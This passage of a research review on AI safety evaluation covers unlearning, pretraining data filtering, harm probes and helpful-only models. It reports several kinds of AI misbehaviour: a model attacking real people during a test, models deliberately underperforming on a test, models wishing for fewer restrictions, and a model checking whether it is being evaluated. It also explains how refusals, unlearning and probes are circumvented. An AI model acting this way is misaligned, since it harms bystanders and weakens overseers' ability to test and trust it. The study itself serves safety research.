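| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so safety training had evidently changed whether the models helped while leaving their knowledge intact. As released, the 1B and 405B models look almost equally safe, but without safeguards the larger one is twice as capable. Knowledge explains only part of that difference, since the larger model also complied more often after the same kind of safeguard removal.

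The gap widens overall with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it dips at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the requests. A small gap can therefore mean weak safeguards instead of little knowledge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model even had a negative gap, complying with 74% of the biology requests before the further training and 51% after.

The result also depends on how the safeguards are removed. Editing out the refusal direction raised the 8B model's compliance to 98% and its gap to 0.73. The product could overstate the danger if a model knows the test's harmless facts but not the harmful ones an attacker would need.

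### What the knowledge test covers

The multiple-choice questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the specialists wrote about facts close to the dangerous ones. One question asks whether mustard gas is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature. The first release had 4,157 questions. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, more than half of them on cybersecurity.

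To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. They caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, since a model without the knowledge probably can't help.

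The biology questions are also partly guessable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option, without reading the question, gets 46% of them right. The smallest Llama model's score of 57% is only 11 points higher.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose its knowledge of one subject and keep the rest. Along with their benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method that distorts the model's hidden states for text on the dangerous subject and keeps them close to the originals for ordinary text. Most later studies test a revised version, called RMU, that pushes the distorted states in a random direction.

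The original method looked very successful. Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the right answers from the model's hidden states, and the probes did little better than chance. They took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge.

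A score near chance doesn't prove that a model has lost its harmful knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr's hidden states as it ran cut its accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. The weights never changed, so they still held everything the model had learned.

### Looking for what is left

The simplest check is to ask the question in another way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question, or first showing the model five example questions, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. A tenfold rise must start from 10% or less, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably a failure to answer properly. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025)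 also describes recovering supposedly lost facts by emphasising key words in the prompt, without changing the model.

Such successes show that knowledge survived, but a failed attempt shows little, since a different wording might have worked. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore worked directly with the model's internals. It compared RMU and NPO, another unlearning method, with ordinary training to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

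| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After training on ten examples without the tested facts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After editing the hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten examples that don't contain the answers can't teach a model hundreds of facts about biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already. By this test, RMU was easier to undo than plain refusal training, even though RMU is meant to remove the knowledge itself. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it also damaged general knowledge more than RMU did.

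The second row undermines the earlier evidence from probes. Reading the RMU model's middle layers revealed almost no knowledge, yet editing its hidden states restored all of the lost accuracy. RMU fills those states with noise, which hides the knowledge from probes without removing it from the weights. Finding knowledge with a probe is good evidence that the model has it, but noise may be the only reason a probe finds none.

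A model that recovers its accuracy may still not work well as an assistant. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% with one prompt-based method, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

#### Relearning speed and independent facts

Another approach is to retrain the model on the lost subject and measure how quickly its performance returns. Fast recovery suggests that the training uncovered old knowledge instead of teaching it again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), for example, fine-tuning on harmless public text raised one unlearned model's average score on WMDP answers from 1.27 to 6.2. The models pruned by Orgad and colleagues also regained most of their ability to give harmful answers with further training.

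Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that there is no natural baseline for how quickly a model relearns a subject. If a model recovers the knowledge after 200 retraining steps, nobody knows how many steps a model that had never learned the subject would have needed. The retraining text may also contain the answers, so the model could be learning them from that text rather than recovering them.

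Their solution starts from a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero:

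I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and have the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Any large gain on the remaining facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

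recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

If the original model scores 70% on the held-out facts and the unlearned model scores 63%, the recovery rate is 90%. A model that had lost the facts could still guess a quarter of them correctly, which would give a recovery rate of about 36% rather than zero.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested. It was much lower for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just beforehand, at under 35% for two of the three methods. Tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because if the model hid each one differently, uncovering some might not uncover the others.

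*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that looked best before retraining tended to show the largest recovery in accuracy afterwards. With RMU on Zephyr, accuracy rose 28 percentage points from near chance. But one model had been so badly damaged that retraining seemed to repair its general ability instead of restoring the target knowledge, so evaluators also need to check whether accuracy rises on unrelated questions.

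### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data instead. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after filtering out documents about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Their performance on unrelated tests didn't suffer.

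The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid those safeguards. These were base models, and even the unfiltered one reached only about 50% on the standard biology questions, so the result may not hold for much stronger models.

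Filtered models also provide the missing baseline for relearning speed, because they show how long a subject takes to learn when it was mostly absent from training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. To reach the unfiltered level, the filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

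*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against medical text at regular intervals during pretraining. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in the biology experiments, where it held up through 300 million tokens of further training. The studies used different models and subjects, and they also used different tests to decide when filtering had failed. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the text of medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little to teach a model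 much medicine but perhaps enough to teach it how medical articles are written.

Some developers already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data before anyone had tested how well this protection survives fine-tuning in such models.

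### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still recognise medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, even without the knowledge to answer medical questions competently. Linear probes could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. When the researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions, the model with the medical words hidden refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests.

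However, the model was recognizing a subject rather than harm. Rathi and Radford suspect that it had only learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, and it was poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could refuse all questions about poisons, but it would have trouble telling whether a question came from a worried parent or a poisoner.

Filtering has also worked less well against toxic language than against technical knowledge. Models trained on less toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a weapon, but needs no such facts to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. On that view, filtering can limit what a model can do but is a poor way to shape how it tends to behave.

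### Is retained knowledge a safety failure?

Developers train models to refuse in order to control how people use harmful knowledge, not to erase it. A doctor treating a poisoning needs to know what the poison does, a content moderator needs to recognise bomb-making instructions, and someone defending a network needs to understand how attacks work. Unlearning can remove this useful knowledge too. Li and colleagues' method preserved scores in college biology and computer science but sharply lowered them in introductory virology and computer security. Deeb and Roger, whose test of unlearning is among the strictest, accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

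This is a good answer to anyone who treats every remaining fact as a defect, but a high refusal rate still doesn't show that a model is harmless. A refusal rate of 98% measures how often the model refuses while its safeguards are in place, so how much the hidden knowledge matters depends on who can remove those safeguards.

Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. The developer can't monitor private copies, withdraw them or stop people from modifying them, so the model's capability without safeguards is the more relevant figure. The difficulty for an attacker still matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop someone who can already fine-tune a model, but that a lack of good training material on a dangerous subject might, given how much expert work went into even the harmless WMDP questions. Filtering the training data forces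 an attacker to find that material. Refusal training and current unlearning methods mostly don't, because the model already contains what the attacker wants.

When a company sells fine-tuning access but keeps the weights, customers can weaken refusals, sometimes by accident. However, the company can inspect their training data and test the resulting model before anyone uses it.

The harmful knowledge a model retains matters least when the company keeps the weights private and monitors use, because it can screen requests and answers and close accounts. These controls sometimes fail, and how bad the failure is then depends on that knowledge.

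Removing knowledge from a model's weights also offers less protection when the model can search the web. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when given the relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that this adds little danger if a person could have found the same passage unaided. They also note that a company could offer everyone a model without the dangerous knowledge and give only vetted researchers a database that supplies it. Li and colleagues propose a similar arrangement with two models, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

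## What internal probes can and cannot show

Probes are the main alternative to counting refusals. They use a model's hidden states to predict whether a request is harmful before the model writes anything, so they can detect that a model recognizes harm even when it doesn't refuse. But like a judge, a probe is a classifier that may respond to wording instead of harm, and its results depend on the test requests and the threshold.

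### A detector built on the model's own harm signal

Latent Guard, the detector introduced in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, checks whether the hidden state for a request is closer to the model's typical states for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Its most striking result came from persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with reasons to help. On those that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content.

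All these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard probably wasn't doing that, because it was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. In their conference slides, the researchers describe it as competitive with Llama Guard 3, with its main advantages on these two kinds of request.

Other detectors that read hidden states have done well. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* describes one that combines probes from several layers and misses half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals do. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks how the harm signal changes from layer to layer. On jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best separate guard model. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with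 the share of alarms that are correct.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an independent test in which Latent Guard looked weaker. The test used 670 plain harmful requests and 750 harmless ones, a third of which were written to sound harmful. The last column gives the share of harmful requests caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

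| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | Text | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two results are compatible because Llorente-Saguer tested only undisguised requests. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) found a similar split with a different probe. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 64.7%, but on jailbreaks Llama Guard caught 28.9% and the probe caught 59.5%. Both detectors wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of harmless prompts. A good text classifier therefore seems better for plain requests, while a probe can help with disguised ones.

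### Harmful intent and successful attacks

A disguised request can be harmful without getting a harmful answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether an internal score that detects harmful intent also picks out the attacks that work. A request's intent is the same whichever model receives it, but an attack's success also depends on the model, how its answer is sampled and the judge that evaluates the answer.

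The experiment used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals in JailbreakBench, with a plain and a disguised version of each. Both groups got the same five kinds of disguise, so the kind of disguise couldn't be used to tell whether a goal was harmful. Llama 3.1 8B answered all 400 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

To compute the score, the researchers inserted three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and measured how strongly the last input position attended to them. A classifier trained on other harmful and harmless prompts turned these measurements into the score. Because the vectors stayed in the same place, a disguise couldn't change where the researchers measured attention. They removed the vectors before the model wrote its answers.

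| Measure | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Disguising the requests made harmful answers more common and made the requests score as less harmful. The last row compares only harmful requests with one another. Its figure for plain requests is based on just five successes, so the 0.220 for disguised requests is more reliable.

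#### Why an AUROC below 0.5 means a reversed ranking

Here the AUROC compares the harm score of each successful attack with that of each failed one. With 27 successes and 73 failures, there are 1,971 pairs. An AUROC of 0.220 means that the successful attack had the higher score in about 430 pairs and the failed one did in about 1,540. A score with no information about success would split the pairs evenly, giving 0.5, and a score that ranked every success below every failure would give 0.

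Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.780, but a filter that blocked the lowest-scoring requests would block harmless ones first, because they score low too.

A score can measure recognition and still produce a reversed ranking. If a model refuses the requests that it most clearly recognises as harmful, the ones it helps with will tend to have weaker harm signals. A good measure of recognition would then rank successes below failures, as this score did. The result counts against using the score to predict success, but Luo and colleagues don't dispute that such scores can detect harmful intent. Their own tentative explanation is that disguises weaken the features that the score relies on and separately change whether the model complies.

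#### What the reversal does to a filter

Luo and colleagues then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 5.7%.

| Disguised harmful requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that would have failed | 31 of 73 | 42 of 73 |
| Attacks that would have succeeded | 4 of 27 | 23 of 27 |

Most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. Of the requests that passed the filter, 35% got a harmful answer, up from 27% without the filter.

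The filter still helped, cutting the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Random blocking that stopped the same share of harmless requests would have prevented only one or two. Luo and colleagues attribute only 24% of the leakage to the reversed ranking. They attribute 53% to requests that the filter would have missed even without a disguise, and 23% to the general drop in scores caused by disguises.

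#### How general the reversal is

Four other internal scores showed the same pattern on Llama, with AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248. One of them inserted nothing into the prompt, so the added vectors didn't cause the reversal. With Qwen3 as a second judge, there were only 14 successes instead of 27, but the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

Results for other models were less uniform. With scores from each model's own attention, the AUROC for success was 0.078 for Qwen and 0.470 for Mistral. Qwen had only ten successes, and Mistral already complied with 68% of the plain requests, so disguises had little room to increase compliance. Across seven stronger attacks on Llama, each scored by two judges, six of the 14 AUROCs were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it. A harm score therefore predicts success poorly in these tests, but the relationship isn't reversed for every model and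 attack.

The audit also isn't a direct test of Latent Guard, which flagged most of the successful persuasion prompts sent to Qwen2. Latent Guard uses the model's harm signal at the request's last token. Luo and colleagues measured attention from the last input position, where hidden states reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. Measuring at different positions may explain part of the difference in results.

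#### Training a probe on outcomes

The same attention measurements could predict whether Llama would give a harmful answer when the researchers trained a classifier on that outcome. They kept all versions of each goal together in either the training set or the test set. The AUROC for disguised requests rose from 0.220 to 0.930. It fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the labels as a check.

Learning which disguises work best may explain some of this success, but probably not all of it. A baseline given the success rate of each disguise had a much lower AUROC, about 0.77, and the new classifier still reached 0.875 on a kind of disguise left out of its training. On WildJailbreak, a collection of more natural jailbreak prompts, the new classifier reached only 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

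The model's internal measurements therefore contained information about whether an attack would work that the harm score missed. But training on outcomes requires real answers and a judge to label them, which reintroduces the judge's errors. With Qwen3's labels, the AUROC for disguised requests was 0.883. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes trained on attack success did worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

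### Information that the model may not use

Even an accurate probe may read information that has no effect on the model's answer. Llorente-Saguer found two directions, about 73 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.3), that both separated harmful from harmless requests in the same chat models. One came from the last input token, and the other from the highest value that each number in the hidden state reached anywhere in the prompt. Removing the first direction from the hidden states changed the AUROC of a newly fitted probe of the second kind by at most 0.02.

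Both directions worked well for detection, so good detection can't show which one the model uses, if either. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how the researcher reads the hidden states, and that finding the model's own mechanism takes a different kind of experiment.

As a control, researchers can push the hidden states along the direction, as in the reply inversion test, and check whether the model's judgement or answer changes. They should also push by the same amount along random directions, because any large disturbance might change an answer.

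Llorente-Saguer tested four models whose refusal direction had been removed. Probes for harmful intent had AUROCs on these models within 0.003 of those on the original chat models. A tester who saw only the probe results couldn't tell the modified models from the originals.

### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

When harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, as in Cao and colleagues' main test, a probe can succeed by learning any difference between the collections. For example, every AdvBench request that Llorente-Saguer used ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless requests from Alpaca did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Probes at the request's last token are especially vulnerable to this problem because that token may be the full stop. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probes.

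Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, then tested them on other collections. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the training collections but often fell sharply on unfamiliar collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless requests in Dolly but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, so it labelled almost everything harmless.

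To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure. A question about making a bomb, for instance, became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The probes had evidently relied more on phrasing than on subject. Single words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful.

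The models did much better than the probes. When asked directly, three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each of two harmful and two harmless collections. A probe can therefore fail on a model that recognises harm. It can also succeed by detecting information that the model doesn't use.

#### How well probes transfer to new sources

Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred much better than Wang and colleagues' did. He fitted them on AdvBench and Alpaca, and they separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in all 12 models. Two differences may explain this. His harmful datasets resemble one another, and JailbreakBench includes requests from the other two. He also measured ranking, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which often transfers worse.

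Fomin ran a broader test with 18 collections of prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents to hijack a model. Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing and trained on the rest, whereas ordinary cross-validation trains and tests on different prompts from the same collections.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole collection left out |
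|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These probes kept a good deal of their ability on average, but their performance varied widely between collections. On collections held out of its training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes were also weaker on sources outside their training data, so their results fit a wider pattern.

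Another classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the hidden states contain plenty of information about the source. Leaving whole collections out of training reveals a probe's dependence on the source but doesn't remove it. Fomin tried seven standard ways to reduce that dependence, and none closed the gap. Removing the directions that best identified the source slightly reduced accuracy on new collections, apparently because those directions overlap with the ones that indicate an attack.

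#### Controls for length and disguise

Researchers can match requests for length, as Cao and colleagues did, or train a classifier on length alone. In Luo and colleagues' data, a length-only classifier had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, so length couldn't account for their score's performance. A classifier based on word frequencies can test vocabulary in the same way. Wang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar collections, so a probe could add little there.

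A study of disguised requests also needs harmless requests in the same disguise as a control. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, for instance by shifting every letter, the score separated them from ordinary harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the harmless requests too, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, because the score had been detecting the encoding.

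### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A monitor needs a threshold for flagging requests as well as a good ranking of them. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, Latent Guard would catch 576 of the harmful requests if it performed as it did in Llorente-Saguer's test. It would also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 18 would be harmful. A small increase in the false positive rate would add thousands more false alarms.

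AUROC averages a probe's performance over all possible thresholds, so it can hide large differences at the strict thresholds a service needs. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a probe, with average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a 1% false positive rate, the first caught 79.7% of harmful requests and the second 70.6%.

Luo and colleagues found that thresholds transferred as poorly as they had for Cao and colleagues' probes. They chose a threshold using harmless prompts from their original data, then applied it to WildJailbreak. The AUROC for harmful intent was still 0.850, but the old threshold caught only 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold chosen using the new prompts caught 25%. To control for this, researchers can reset the threshold for each new source and report the share of harmful prompts caught at a fixed, low false positive rate.

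Training a model can change the threshold a probe needs or the direction that represents harm. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe on the base model and applied it to the chat version. Its AUROC was still high, at 0.922, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. A probe fitted on the chat version caught 75.1%. The harm direction had turned by 73 degrees between the two versions, so when a probe fitted on an earlier version fails, a tester should compare it with one fitted on the new version.

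### Models that keep their hidden states private

Normally, only the developer of a closed model can run a probe on it, because outsiders receive only the model's text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

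Probes need little extra computation because they reuse hidden states the model already computes. The best ones detected harmful requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked better still, with the probe handling clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Gemini, which had to examine fewer than 10% of the prompts.

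These probes also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where an average over thousands of tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average helped, but the probes also needed varied training data to perform reliably. The new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the probe.

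Fomin suggests that companies using someone else's closed model run a smaller open model alongside it and probe that one, or use probes to develop a classifier that reads only text. Either method could detect harmful requests, but the result would come from a different system and so wouldn't show what the closed model recognised. To learn that, an outside tester needs the developer to give access to the model's internals, or has to rely on the model's answers, such as its ratings in a self-audit.

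### Which questions need a probe and which need answers

A probe is most useful for testing whether a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests internally when its answers no longer show a difference. Predicting what the model will do still requires looking at its answers.

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the hidden states distinguish harmful from harmless requests? | A probe tested on new sources, with controls for wording, length and disguise |
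| Did further training remove that distinction? | A frozen probe and a newly fitted one |
| Does the distinction affect what the model does? | Changes to the hidden states, followed by a check of the answers |
| Can the model report that a request is harmful? | A self-audit that includes harmless requests |
| Will the model help with a particular request? | Several sampled answers, or a probe trained on outcomes and checked against new answers |
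| Would the help be useful to an attacker? | An assessment of the full answer |

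## Measuring disposition instead of single answers

A probe reading or a labelled answer describes how a model handled one request. Developers usually want to know the model's disposition, including how it will act in the many situations that nobody has tested. For a single behaviour, such as helping with fraud, a simple formula averages the tendency over situations:

overall tendency = Σ w(s) × p(s)

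Here p(s) is the chance that the model helps in situation s, and w(s) is that situation's share of all the fraud requests the model receives. Suppose 70% are plain requests, 25% come with a cover story, and 5% are tasks for an agent (a model that acts on its own with software tools). If the model helps with 2% of the plain requests, 20% of the cover stories and 60% of the agent tasks, its overall tendency to help is 9.4%. A test of plain requests alone would give 2%. The separate figures matter as well as the average, because agent tasks are only 5% of the requests but account for almost a third of the harmful help.

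Estimating each p(s) takes repeated sampling. A behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Nobody can sample every situation, so good evidence for a disposition has to include successful predictions about situations that haven't been sampled. If a tester correctly predicts from chat and email results how the model will handle fraud when acting as an agent, that is better evidence of a general tendency than another thousand email tests would be.

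A model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. A self-audit would have shown that the model recognised the harm, but not that it would attack anyway.

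### Misbehaviour that refusal tests miss

The clearest gap between a model's refusals and its disposition appears in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and co-authors described it in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The models still refused many harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

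Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on Qwen3.5-27B. The original model gave almost no coherent harmful answers to StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI requests. The fine-tuned model gave more, though it still explicitly refused some requests. The researchers then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the hidden states and added three times that shift to the original model. With this addition, the original model gave harmful answers to some requests the fine-tuned model had refused. At higher strength, the shift could evidently produce more harmful answers than the fine-tuned model's refusals suggested.

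Training a model to refuse doesn't seem to protect it from emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. A model that refuses almost nothing can therefore behave acceptably on most ordinary questions. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as safety-trained models did after the same fine-tuning.

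Orgad and colleagues found parameters that contribute to emergent misalignment. When they removed these parameters before fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but it spread less to other subjects. In most cases, removing parameters found with one kind of bad data also limited the spread from another kind.

A single misalignment score can hide the difference between refusing less and behaving worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) splits emergent misalignment into parts and defines several of them by refusal, including one that draws on AdvBench, StrongREJECT and plain HarmBench requests. If a tester pooled all the parts, a model that had only stopped refusing could get the same score as one that still refused but had begun giving dangerous advice to people who never asked for it.

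### Models trained never to refuse

Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request. Researchers need them to test dangerous capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. If refusal were independent of a model's other behavior, a helpful-only model would differ from the ordinary model only in not refusing.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines five such models. Three are versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), one is Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B, and one is a Qwen3.5 model with its refusals edited out. Jinx was often badly misaligned on questions from Betley and co-authors. Its answers suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The Sonnet 4 version misbehaved much more rarely, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so it could help more. Most of the five also supported users who expressed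 delusions.

The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 still refused some StrongREJECT requests. When a user questioned a harmful answer that it or Jinx had just given, the model often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing. But questioning an answer hints at disapproval, so some of the regret may be agreement with the user.

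Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, by contrast, a safety reminder restored many refusals in models that reinforcement learning had made harmful. Two models with refusal rates near zero can therefore differ in whether an instruction can make them refuse again.

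The researchers also made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models by fine-tuning them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with maths problems. These models developed many of the same faults and generally became more misaligned as training went on. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data didn't cause serious misalignment, so the examples of harmful compliance were probably responsible.

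Changing the training removed much of the damage without bringing refusals back. The researchers wrote a constitution describing a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it, sometimes adding synthetic documents based on it. The new models complied with StrongREJECT requests about as readily as the first group, so a refusal rate would hardly distinguish the two. But the new models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and more often obeyed system prompts that told them to refuse.

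The models still often validated delusions. Those trained on the synthetic documents more often deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test when a good score would have interfered with a goal they were given. Many helpful-only models also answered a grieving user's question without mentioning the loss, which the ordinary versions almost always acknowledged.

### When a model suspects a test

A test predicts a model's real behaviour only if the model acts much the same outside the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

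Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then:

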